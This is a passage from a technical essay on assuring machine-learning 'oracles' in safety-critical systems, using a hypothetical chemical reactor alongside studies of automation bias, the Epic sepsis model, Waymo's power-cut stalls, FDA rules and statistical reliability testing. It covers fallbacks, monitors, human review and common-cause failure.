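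Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations of what the backup should do. A conventional program that matched the network would make the network unnecessary, but a fallback only has to keep the equipment safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that Simplex does not require its two controllers to provide equivalent functions. Adelard itself lists bringing the system to a safe state as an alternative to a handover.

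The reactor example supports TR 5469. There may be no conventional program that can forecast the peak temperature as well as the network, but a valve and a quench can prevent a runaway without a forecast. The human takeover that Adelard suggests would be the worse choice, because the operator needs 14 minutes.

A conventional backup can sometimes do a version of the same task. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes an aircraft demonstration in which a neural network and a backup planner each proposed a way to avoid another aircraft. A separate program predicted both aircraft's paths and chose between the plans. The tests included a deliberately defective network. This arrangement is easier for aircraft that broadcast their positions than for cars, which have to detect pedestrians themselves.

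Adelard's claim is strongest where staying safe requires the same perception or judgement as the original task. A self-driving car that can no longer rely on its cameras still has to find a safe place to stop. Braking in its lane is a simple fallback, but may be dangerous on a motorway or in front of an ambulance. Engineers should therefore check whether a conventional system can bring the equipment to a safe state from every situation in which they plan to use the oracle. If it can't, they have to restrict the oracle's use, accept a backup that needs AI, or give a person enough time to respond.

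### Returning to normal operation

If the decision logic used one threshold for switching in both directions, a small fluctuation could make the controllers alternate rapidly, which is called *chattering*. Chattering can wear out valves, and it may make the system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Nesti and colleagues prevent it with two thresholds. The simple controller takes over when the pendulum's index reaches 1, and the network regains control only after the index falls below 0.1. The rover has a stricter rule, which requires a person to acknowledge a safety stop before the network can drive again.

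The reactor could chatter because of how its query is worded. The oracle forecasts the peak temperature "if the feed continues at its present rate". Once the system stops the feed, the present rate is zero, so the forecast may fall below the 120 °C limit at the next query. If the program then restarted the feed, the forecast would rise again and the cycle would repeat. Before a restart, the program should query the oracle using the planned feed rate. The engineers could also require working cooling, a forecast below 110 °C for ten minutes and an operator's approval. After a quench, the mixture is diluted and may lie outside the oracle's operating domain, so the oracle should not resume control of that batch.

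Handing control back can cause failures even when the override was justified. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) found that interventions by a human operator made otherwise successful drone missions fail about 65% of the time with a standard network with memory, and 21–25% of the time with networks designed to account for interruptions. A forecaster that uses recent history needs similar testing, because its inputs after a feed stop may be quite unlike those in normal production.

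### False alarms and disabled fallbacks

A fallback that stops production too often creates pressure to disable it. The forecaster's specification allows one false stop a year, but in the previous section's example, the reactor's monitor raised 71 false alarms a day. If the fallback waits for an alarm to persist for three more minutes, a false stop requires four false alarms in a row. This would happen about three times a year if false alarms were independent. But if each false alarm had a 50% chance of being followed by another, the same daily number of alarms would cause four or five false stops a day.

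Engineers can also weaken a fallback when they tune it. Nesti and colleagues made the safety zones at the rover's sides smaller because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They considered this acceptable partly because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled that limit. The safety zones slowed the rover and it still finished the course, but the test shows that an assumption used to justify a smaller zone may later fail.

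The requirements for the F-16's ground-collision system include terrain data accurate enough to avoid nuisance activations, recorded data about each activation, and a way for the pilot to turn the system off. An off switch is useful if the fallback malfunctions, but time spent switched off counts against the fallback's reliability. If the reactor's engineers claim a PFD of 0.1 for the automatic fallback and operators disable it 10% of the time, the disabled time alone uses up the whole allowance, leaving none for valve or sensor failures. The plant should record every bypass, limit how long it lasts and require other protection meanwhile. If the fallback quenched the reaction only when the vessel was warming, and otherwise just stopped the feed, false alarms would also be less disruptive and operators less tempted to bypass it.

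### The San Francisco power cut

A fallback that handles occasional problems well may fail when many systems need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five of them were crowding the intersection outside his home.

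Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation that they are making the safest choice. During a large power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. Requests for confirmation spiked, and the backlog delayed some responses and added to congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

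Such a backlog can grow quickly. In an invented example, a remote team can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receives 5, so cars hardly have to wait. If a power cut raises this to 20 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 requests are waiting, and a new one takes another 20 minutes to reach the front. An average taken from normal days would not predict this delay, because it treats the requests as independent.

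A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car separately.

Waymo eventually paused its service in the area and told the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. It is now giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce confirmation requests, but it relies more on the cars' own decisions. Waymo did not publish how many of the 7,000 crossings needed confirmation, so the total is limited evidence of how well the cars would handle dark intersections without it.

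A chemical plant could face the same problem if a power cut stopped the cooling of several reactors. One operator might receive alarms from all of them, and a shared quench tank might hold enough liquid for only one. If the quench depended on an electric pump, the power cut that made it necessary would also disable it. Engineers can avoid this by fitting each reactor with a feed valve that a spring closes when power fails and its own quench tank that compressed gas can empty without a pump.

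## When a person acts on the advice

In the reactor's time budget, the operator responded too late to prevent a runaway. Many oracles advise on less urgent matters, and a person reads the answer and decides what to do. Most of the evidence on whether that person is an effective safeguard against wrong answers comes from medicine.

### What makes a person a safeguard

Adelard distinguishes three levels of human involvement. With a *human in command*, the AI acts only on request and only on specified tasks. With a *human in the loop*, a person mediates all decisions or the most important ones. With a *human on the loop*, the AI acts while a person supervises and can intervene. An operator who approves each new feed rate at the reactor is in the loop, but would be on the loop if a program applied the rate unless the operator objected. Adelard considers a human in the loop the most realistic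 level for nuclear sites, but warns that it may not suit rapid decisions or large volumes of data. At the reactor, the operator receives one recommendation a minute, which is already too many to review carefully.

The operator needs enough time to check the advice and then act. The operator also needs information that does not come from the oracle, such as a separate display of vessel temperature and cooling flow, because someone who sees only the forecast has little basis for questioning it.

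According to Adelard, operators have to be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools, and to know how the AI might fail. This competence is harder to maintain when they use an AI adviser every day, because they get less practice without it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study of doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After AI assistance became routine, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study only compared results before and after AI was introduced, so something else may have caused the decline.

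Finally, the operator needs the authority to reject the system's advice. If the plant's managers demand an explanation for every rejected recommendation but never for an accepted one, operators will learn to accept the recommendations.

In the earlier example, bad advice caused 0.3 upsets a year when the operators followed all of it, but the rupture target allowed only 0.16. To meet the target, they would have to reject at least 47% of the harmful recommendations while still accepting the good ones. If they rejected half of all advice at random, bad advice would cause 0.15 upsets a year, but the adviser would avert only 40% of the upsets from cooling failures instead of 80%. The total would be 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.27 upsets a year, more than the 0.2 without an adviser.

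### Automation bias in experiments

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on suggestions from an automated system. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), divides the resulting errors into two kinds. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

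Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, but some of the other 40 were wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports that the radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but that when it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 45.5% for very experienced readers.

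These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. A pilot study that Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026 compares readers' performance with and without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the tool missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the tool and 39% with it.

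A reader who catches 39% of the tool's misses has a PFD of 0.61 as a safeguard against them, which is a risk reduction factor of 1.6. Without the tool, the same readers would have achieved a factor of about 3.4. IEC 61511 allows a maximum of 10 for an ordinary control system.

Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less at the cancers the tool had missed. They made 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47, and each fixation was about 4% shorter. These changes seem too small to explain the whole drop in sensitivity. Perhaps the readers also gave less weight to the features they saw.

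By contrast, when the tool marked a harmless area, the readers correctly cleared 39% of cases, compared with 21% when they read alone. Chen's team concluded that developers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false prompts. But false prompts appeared to mislead inexperienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times both with and without AI.

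Experience protected readers completely in the aneurysm study but only partly in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. All three experiments were small and contained far more AI errors than normal work would, which makes the errors easier to study but may also affect how much people trust the system. At the reactor, harmful advice would come about once in 1.75 million recommendations. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, while the reactor's operators might go three years before seeing a wrong one.

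A person with an adviser can still do better overall. Sánchez describes a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 participants, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading by two radiologists found 5.0. The AI also reduced the reading workload by 44%, without increasing the rate of false alarms among healthy women.

These findings are compatible with Chen's. If an AI tool misses 10% of cancers and readers catch 32 percentage points fewer of those than they would without it, overall sensitivity falls by 3.2 points. An improvement of 3.6 points on the other 90% would make up for that. But a safety argument that counts the person as a check on the AI depends on how well the person performs when the AI is wrong, and in those cases the advice made the readers worse.

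### Alarm fatigue and the Epic sepsis model

People can also trust an adviser too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024) calls rejecting an algorithm's information *algorithmic aversion*. A common cause is *alarm fatigue*, in which people stop responding to a system because most of its alarms are false, as they were for the reactor's confidence monitor.

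Detecting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is a natural use for an adviser because early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had published a large test of its accuracy.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Its AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

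The alerts covered 843 sepsis cases, so about one alerted stay in eight was a real case. In most of these, clinicians gave antibiotics in time without needing the model's help, but 183 patients had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to deal with alerts in about 38 stays to find one such patient.

One reason may be that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model was partly repeating the doctor's judgement. An adviser and its user can catch each other's mistakes only if they have separate information.

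Epic's own tests had given better results, partly because the company used billing codes to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considered its definition of sepsis imprecise and not clinically meaningful. As with the retinal images, the measured error rate depended on who decided the right answer. Results also depended on the hospital, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites tests of the first version with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

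Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems and found that it did better than the first version at every site. For the comparison below, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the patients who developed sepsis.

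| Health system | AUROC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The thresholds show why each hospital has to test the model for itself. At Emory's threshold of 37, the same software would flag fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis patients. The test also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

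Hospitals can suppress repeated alerts for the same patient. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alerts, but a pause cannot make the remaining alerts more accurate. They suggest that nurses screen the alerts or that teams do so in meetings, which adds another human check and takes staff time.

An adviser can also influence the data later used to evaluate it. The 2026 test counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid. An alert might prompt those orders and so appear correct. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely because the recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

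By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Language models as advisers

Ladkin's account leaves out language models, though staff can now ask them about almost anything. Adelard mentions that a language model might summarise plant data for nuclear operators. The reactor's forecaster answers one precisely worded query, but an operator might ask a language model whether a vibration is dangerous, how to free a valve, or whether it is safe to restart.

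*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who had access to the language model GPT-4 with doctors who had only conventional resources. The 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*). The median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez, so the doctors who had GPT-4 failed to benefit from most of its correct answers.

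People also make the opposite error and follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) compared doctors given advice containing errors with doctors given error-free advice. All had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. Sánchez reports that the wrong advice still misled them, so neither training nor voluntary use was enough to prevent automation bias.

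There are other randomised trials of open-ended diagnostic reasoning besides the GPT-4 study, which Sánchez calls the only one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient-care tasks. It also cites work suggesting that the benefit may be larger when doctors have training in AI or when the model is part of a collaborative procedure. Its own randomised simulation, in which doctors received spoken suggestions while still questioning the patient, also found signs of over-reliance.

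These percentages come from doctors working through invented cases, so engineers should not apply them directly to technicians working on a plant. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. If a maintenance technician asks for the tightening torque of a bolt, a language model can return the relevant line of the manual, which the technician can check in seconds. But there may be nothing comparable to check if the technician asks whether a worn bearing will last another month. Engineers could restrict the model to questions whose answers are easy to check, and send the others to a specialist.

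### From noticing a problem to correcting it

Adelard divides human oversight into eight activities. The table applies them to the earlier blockage, in which the vessel soon passed the forecast peak.

| Activity | At the reactor | What the design has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Problem detection | The operator feels that the forecast looks too low | Measured temperatures beside the forecasts |
| Problem indication | The operator tells the shift supervisor | A known contact and no penalty for a false alarm |
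| Error detection | They see that the vessel has passed the forecast peak | A record of earlier forecasts |
| Error indication | They report the error to someone who can act on it | A reporting route that works at night |
| Error explanation | An engineer traces the error to missing blockage data | A link from the network to its training data |
| Error investigation | The engineer replays the readings and questions the operators | Stored inputs, outputs and software versions |
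| Error control | The operator stops the feed | A stop button that works without the oracle |
| Error correction | The developers retrain and retest the network | Procedures for changing the model |

Adelard lists error control near the end, but an operator with ten minutes to stop the feed should stop it as soon as they suspect the forecast is wrong. The operator therefore needs permission to do so without first proving the error. Adelard also recommends that users be able to edit parameters, refine the output and return to an earlier trusted state.

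The experiments suggest showing the evidence before the advice. An operator who sees the temperature and cooling flow before the recommendation has a chance to notice a cooling failure that the oracle has missed. The program could also have the operator enter their own feed rate before it shows the oracle's. Sánchez describes a similar ideal for doctors, who would form their own hypotheses before considering the AI's output as one piece of evidence, but presents it as a concept rather than a tested method.

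Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice does not remove the bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists graded mammograms alone and then reconsidered them with AI. Some changed a grade because the AI had flagged something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than their own judgement. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Recording both judgements lets engineers see later how often operators abandoned a correct decision because of the oracle's advice. The procedure takes time, so it suits planning a batch better than responding to an emergency.

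The screen should also show the limits of the oracle's operating domain, for instance that its tests covered pump failures but not blockages. However, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. If a monitor can detect that the reactor is outside the domain, returning "no answer" is safer than displaying a forecast with a warning.

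### The FDA's test of independent review

US law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device, partly on the assumption that a professional will check its advice. Software that analyses medical images or signals such as heart traces does not qualify. Other software can qualify if, among other conditions, it is intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

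In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how it works, what data they used and how well it performed in validation. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. Software for urgent, critical decisions fails the test because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but it does intend to enforce them for a version that predicts the risk in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

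The experiments support excluding urgent decisions from the exemption, since people rely more on advice that they cannot easily verify. They give much less reason to expect that a professional who can review the basis of a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Wrong advice misled the radiologists in the mammography studies even though they could see the whole image and were trained to interpret it. Those studies do not test the rule directly, because image-analysis software is outside the exemption. But wrong advice also misled the doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

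The FDA's test also concerns what the developer intends and provides. The FDA says developers may need usability tests in some cases, but it sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that users must reject. The test is a reasonable aid for deciding which software needs regulation, but passing it gives a safety engineer no figure for risk reduction. FDA clearance often provides little evidence of benefit either. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) found that studies had evaluated only three of the 1,357 devices on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

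Generative AI, which includes language models, may get different rules. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market yet used it in a regulated way. In August the FDA had published a discussion paper, which is not guidance. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026), the paper proposes adjusting requirements to a device's clinical significance and autonomy. It also proposes a "competency assessment" modelled on doctors' training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

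*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) states that healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of such devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The sepsis model only partly supports this. Epic could improve the model, but only tests at each hospital showed how many alerts the staff there would face.

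An engineer who wants safety credit for a human check can measure how often the check fails. Suppose the reactor's oracle proposes a feed schedule the day before each batch, which gives an operator time to review it with a conventional simulator. The engineers could hide dangerous schedules among the ordinary ones and count how many the operators reject. To claim a PFD of 0.1 with 95% confidence, they would need 29 independent, representative dangerous schedules, and the operators would have to reject all of them. The engineers should spread these schedules over many months of normal work, because operators who expect a test are more alert than usual.

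## Calculating the risk of the combined system

Engineers can test an oracle, a monitor, a trip or an operator who reviews feed schedules by presenting dangerous cases and counting the failures. Combining the results is harder because one cause can defeat several protections at once, and a change to one component can make another less effective.

### Testing without failures

If a component has a PFD of p, the chance that it handles n independent, representative demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers need enough demands to bring this chance down to 5%, so that a component with a PFD of p or worse would rarely pass. The number, rounded up, is:

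n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small values of p, this is roughly 3/p. The last column of the table shows how long the reactor would take to produce that many real cooling failures, at one every five years.

| PFD to demonstrate | Demands without a failure | Years of real demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 295 |
| 0.005 | 598 | 2,990 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | about 150,000 |

The result is 95% confidence in the classical sense, which describes how likely the test is to expose a bad component. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) contrasts this with Bayesian confidence, the probability that the failure rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, engineers also have to state what they believed about the failure rate before the test.

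A component with a true PFD of 0.001, five times better than required, would still have a 45% chance of at least one failure in 598 demands, and so of failing the test. If the engineers planned from the start to tolerate one failure, they would need about 950 demands. They can't retrain the network after a failure and repeat the same 598 demands, because the network may have learned those particular cases.

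Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show how quickly testing becomes impractical. They consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If it processes ten inputs a second, it can give a wrong output only about once in 360 trillion inputs. At that rate, a single copy would run for over a million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies tested at once would run for 114 years on average before one of them failed.

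Correcting each fault as it appears does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which removing successive bugs had steadily lowered one program's failure rate. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observe that the strictest requirements are often near or beyond the state of the art, and that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its numerical target. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

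The reactor is an easier case because demands are rare. Butler and Finelli accept that engineers can test a slow system adequately if each test is much shorter than the interval between real demands. If one simulated cooling failure takes ten minutes to run and check, 598 take just over four days.

### When test demands differ from real ones

Those four days of testing are useful only if the simulated failures resemble the real ones. Suppose half of all real cooling failures are pump failures and half are blockages, but the simulator produces nine pump failures for every blockage. If the network misses 1% of pump failures and 20% of blockages, it will miss 2.9% of the simulated failures and 10.5% of the real ones. More tests with the same mixture would only make the 2.9% estimate more precise.

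Replaying plant records has a different weakness, which is that the records contain few independent demands. Ten years of operation include about two cooling failures, and replaying each of them 30 times produces 60 runs but only two independent demands. If the network handles both, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence only that its PFD is below 0.78. Small random changes to the sensor readings would test whether the network tolerates noise, but would not add a new kind of failure.

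A recording also does not change in response to the oracle's actions. If the oracle would have stopped the feed after three minutes, the recorded temperatures still show what happened with the feed running. Engineers can therefore use replay to test whether the oracle detects a problem in time, but they need a simulator or a physical test to find out whether the vessel stays below 140 °C after the feed stops.

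Many short runs can also miss faults that develop slowly. Bloomfield and Rushby note that predictions from testing depend on the future being like the past, so engineers have to rule out effects such as data accumulating in a program's memory. A forecasting computer that slows down after six months of continuous running would pass any number of ten-minute tests if the engineers restarted it each time.

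### Two channels with shared causes

Suppose the reactor's trip has a PFD of 0.02, which is four times the limit, and the engineers add the oracle as a second channel that misses 5% of cooling failures. If the two channels fail independently, the combined PFD is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, a fifth of the limit.

But some causes may disable both. The channels might share a power supply, or a technician might calibrate both temperature sensors with the same faulty instrument. If a share s of the trip's failures also disables the oracle, and the oracle misses 5% of the remaining demands, the combined PFD is:

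0.02 × [s + (1 − s) × 0.05]

| Trip failures that also disable the oracle | Combined PFD | Ruptures a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.000002 |
| 10% | 0.0029 | 0.0000058 |
| 30% | 0.0067 | 0.0000134 |

The result reaches the limit of 0.005 when the share is about 21%. At 30% the reactor misses its target, although neither channel has individually become less reliable.

The engineers cannot determine from operating records whether the true share is 10% or 30%, because with one cooling failure every five years and a PFD of 0.02, the trip fails on a real demand only about once in 250 years. They therefore have to trace every shared sensor, cable, valve, procedure and assumption, and remove as many as they can. Testing the oracle on ordinary cooling failures isn't enough, because the combined risk depends on how it performs when the trip has failed.

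Testing both channels together avoids the need to assume independence. If the combination handles 598 representative demands without failure, it has a PFD below 0.005 with 95% confidence, regardless of how the channels' failures are related. But the test has to include the real sources of shared failure. A simulator that feeds perfect temperatures to both channels would never reveal the faulty calibration.

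Butler and Finelli explain why this approach fails for extreme targets. Suppose each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers might then conclude that the versions fail independently and predict one joint failure in ten billion hours, when the actual rate is a thousand times higher.

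### Two networks instead of one

Engineers might try to improve the oracle by adding a second network that can also stop the feed. If each network misses 5% of cooling failures and their errors are independent, together they miss only 0.25%.

Experience with ordinary software gives little support for that assumption. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but failed together far more often than independence would predict. One explanation is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the formula for two imperfect channels:

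combined PFD = PFD of A × PFD of B + Cov(θA, θB)

Here θ is a channel's chance of failing on a particular kind of demand, and the covariance is positive when the kinds that are difficult for one channel tend to be difficult for the other. Suppose pump failures and blockages are equally common, and each network misses 1% of pump failures and 9% of blockages, or 5% of all cooling failures. Even if the networks' errors are independent within each type of failure, 0.41% of cooling failures get past both networks. Multiplying the two 5% miss rates gives only 0.25%, and the covariance adds the remaining 0.16 percentage points.

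Networks trained on the same simulator may miss the same failures more often than they would if their errors were independent. Engineers can measure the overlap by testing both networks on the same 1,000 simulated failures. Suppose each network misses 50, and 20 of those are missed by both. If the errors were independent, only two or three joint misses would be expected. The pair misses 2% of the failures, so adding the second network has reduced the miss rate from 5% by a factor of 2.5, instead of the factor of 20 expected with independent errors. Allowing for chance in the test, the true joint miss rate could be as high as 2.9% at 95% confidence.

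Adding the second network is still useful, but it reduces the risk of the whole system only slightly if the trip and the oracle share other causes of failure. If 10% of trip failures also disable both networks, reducing the oracle's misses from 5% to 2% lowers the combined PFD only from 0.0029 to 0.0024. Keeping one network and halving that 10% to 5% would lower it to about 0.002. The second network also adds its own false alarms, so the engineers should compare it with using different sensors or a separate power supply before choosing.

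### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming that two channels fail independently. Their work began with the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. Its primary system has about 100,000 lines of software and had to achieve a PFD of 0.001. A much simpler, hard-wired secondary system can also shut down the reactor. Someone might claim that the secondary system contained no faults, but nobody could plausibly claim this about the primary system.

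They call the complex channel A and the simple channel B. B is *perfect* if its design will never cause a critical failure, however many demands it receives. The result is:

combined PFD ≤ PFD of A × probability that B is imperfect

The proof has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so a system failure requires A to fail and B to be imperfect.
2. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
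3. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands. A failure of A on one demand therefore does not change the probability that B is imperfect, provided both probabilities are already known, and they can be multiplied.

A difficult demand can make two imperfect channels fail together, but it can't turn a perfect design into an imperfect one.

The result holds only if either channel can make the equipment safe by itself and the two share as little machinery as possible. The definition of a critical failure must also be right, because proving that B meets a faulty specification does not make B perfect. The formula leaves out failures from worn or broken hardware, so engineers have to add those. If a test ever reveals a design fault in B, engineers can no longer claim that B is perfect and have to replace it.

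In practice nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. Someone who sees A fail may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby handle this with a probability C that a shared fault defeats the whole system:

combined PFD ≤ C + (1 − C) × PFD of A × probability that B is imperfect

In the paper's example, C is 0.00001, the PFD of A is 0.001 and the probability that B is imperfect is 0.01. The result is about 0.00002. Half of this comes from C, so improving either channel could at most halve the total.

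For the reactor, A is the oracle channel with a PFD of 0.05, and B is the conventional trip. Suppose the engineers estimate a 2% chance of a design fault in the trip, a PFD of 0.01 from wear in its sensor and valve, and a C of 0.001. If the wear is independent of the oracle's failures, the combined PFD is at most about 0.001 + 0.05 × (0.02 + 0.01) = 0.0025. This is half the permitted value, but the total would exceed that value if C were 0.004. C is also the hardest of these figures to justify. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) warns that the expensive analyses behind very low accident probabilities are often wrong. British assessors often refuse to accept a claim below about 0.0001 or 0.00001 for any one system, whatever the calculation gives.

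*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) follows up this work. Littlewood and Rushby summarise one of its results as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If engineers are 95% confident that the oracle's PFD is below 0.05, and 90% confident that the probability of a faulty trip design is below 0.02, they can be at least 85% confident that the product of the two probabilities is below 0.001. The rule does not require the beliefs to be independent, but it gives a confidence limit instead of an average risk. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends the approach to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

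A neural network would be a poor choice for B. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) argues that a network is unlikely to achieve possible perfection because attackers can make it give wrong answers in so many ways. It recommends adding a runtime monitor.

### Why a monitor's coverage can change

A monitor's *coverage* is the share of dangerous errors that it catches and that the system then handles safely. Suppose the reactor's oracle gives dangerously wrong answers on 5% of cooling failures and a monitor catches 90% of these. Then dangerous answers get past the monitor on 0.5% of cooling failures. If the fallback fails 2% of the times it is needed, that adds 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.09%, for a total of 0.59%.

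It is tempting to measure the coverage once and reuse it whenever developers improve the network. If they retrained the network and reduced its errors from 5% to 2%, the errors that get through would seem to fall from 0.5% to 0.2%. But the retraining may have removed only errors that the monitor was already catching. In 1,000 cooling failures, the results would then be:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
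|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 20 |
| Caught by the monitor | 45 | 15 |
| Not caught | 5 | 5 |
| Share caught | 90% | 75% |

The monitor has not changed, but its coverage has fallen and just as many errors get through. If retraining had also introduced three new errors that the monitor could not detect, the system would be less safe than before.

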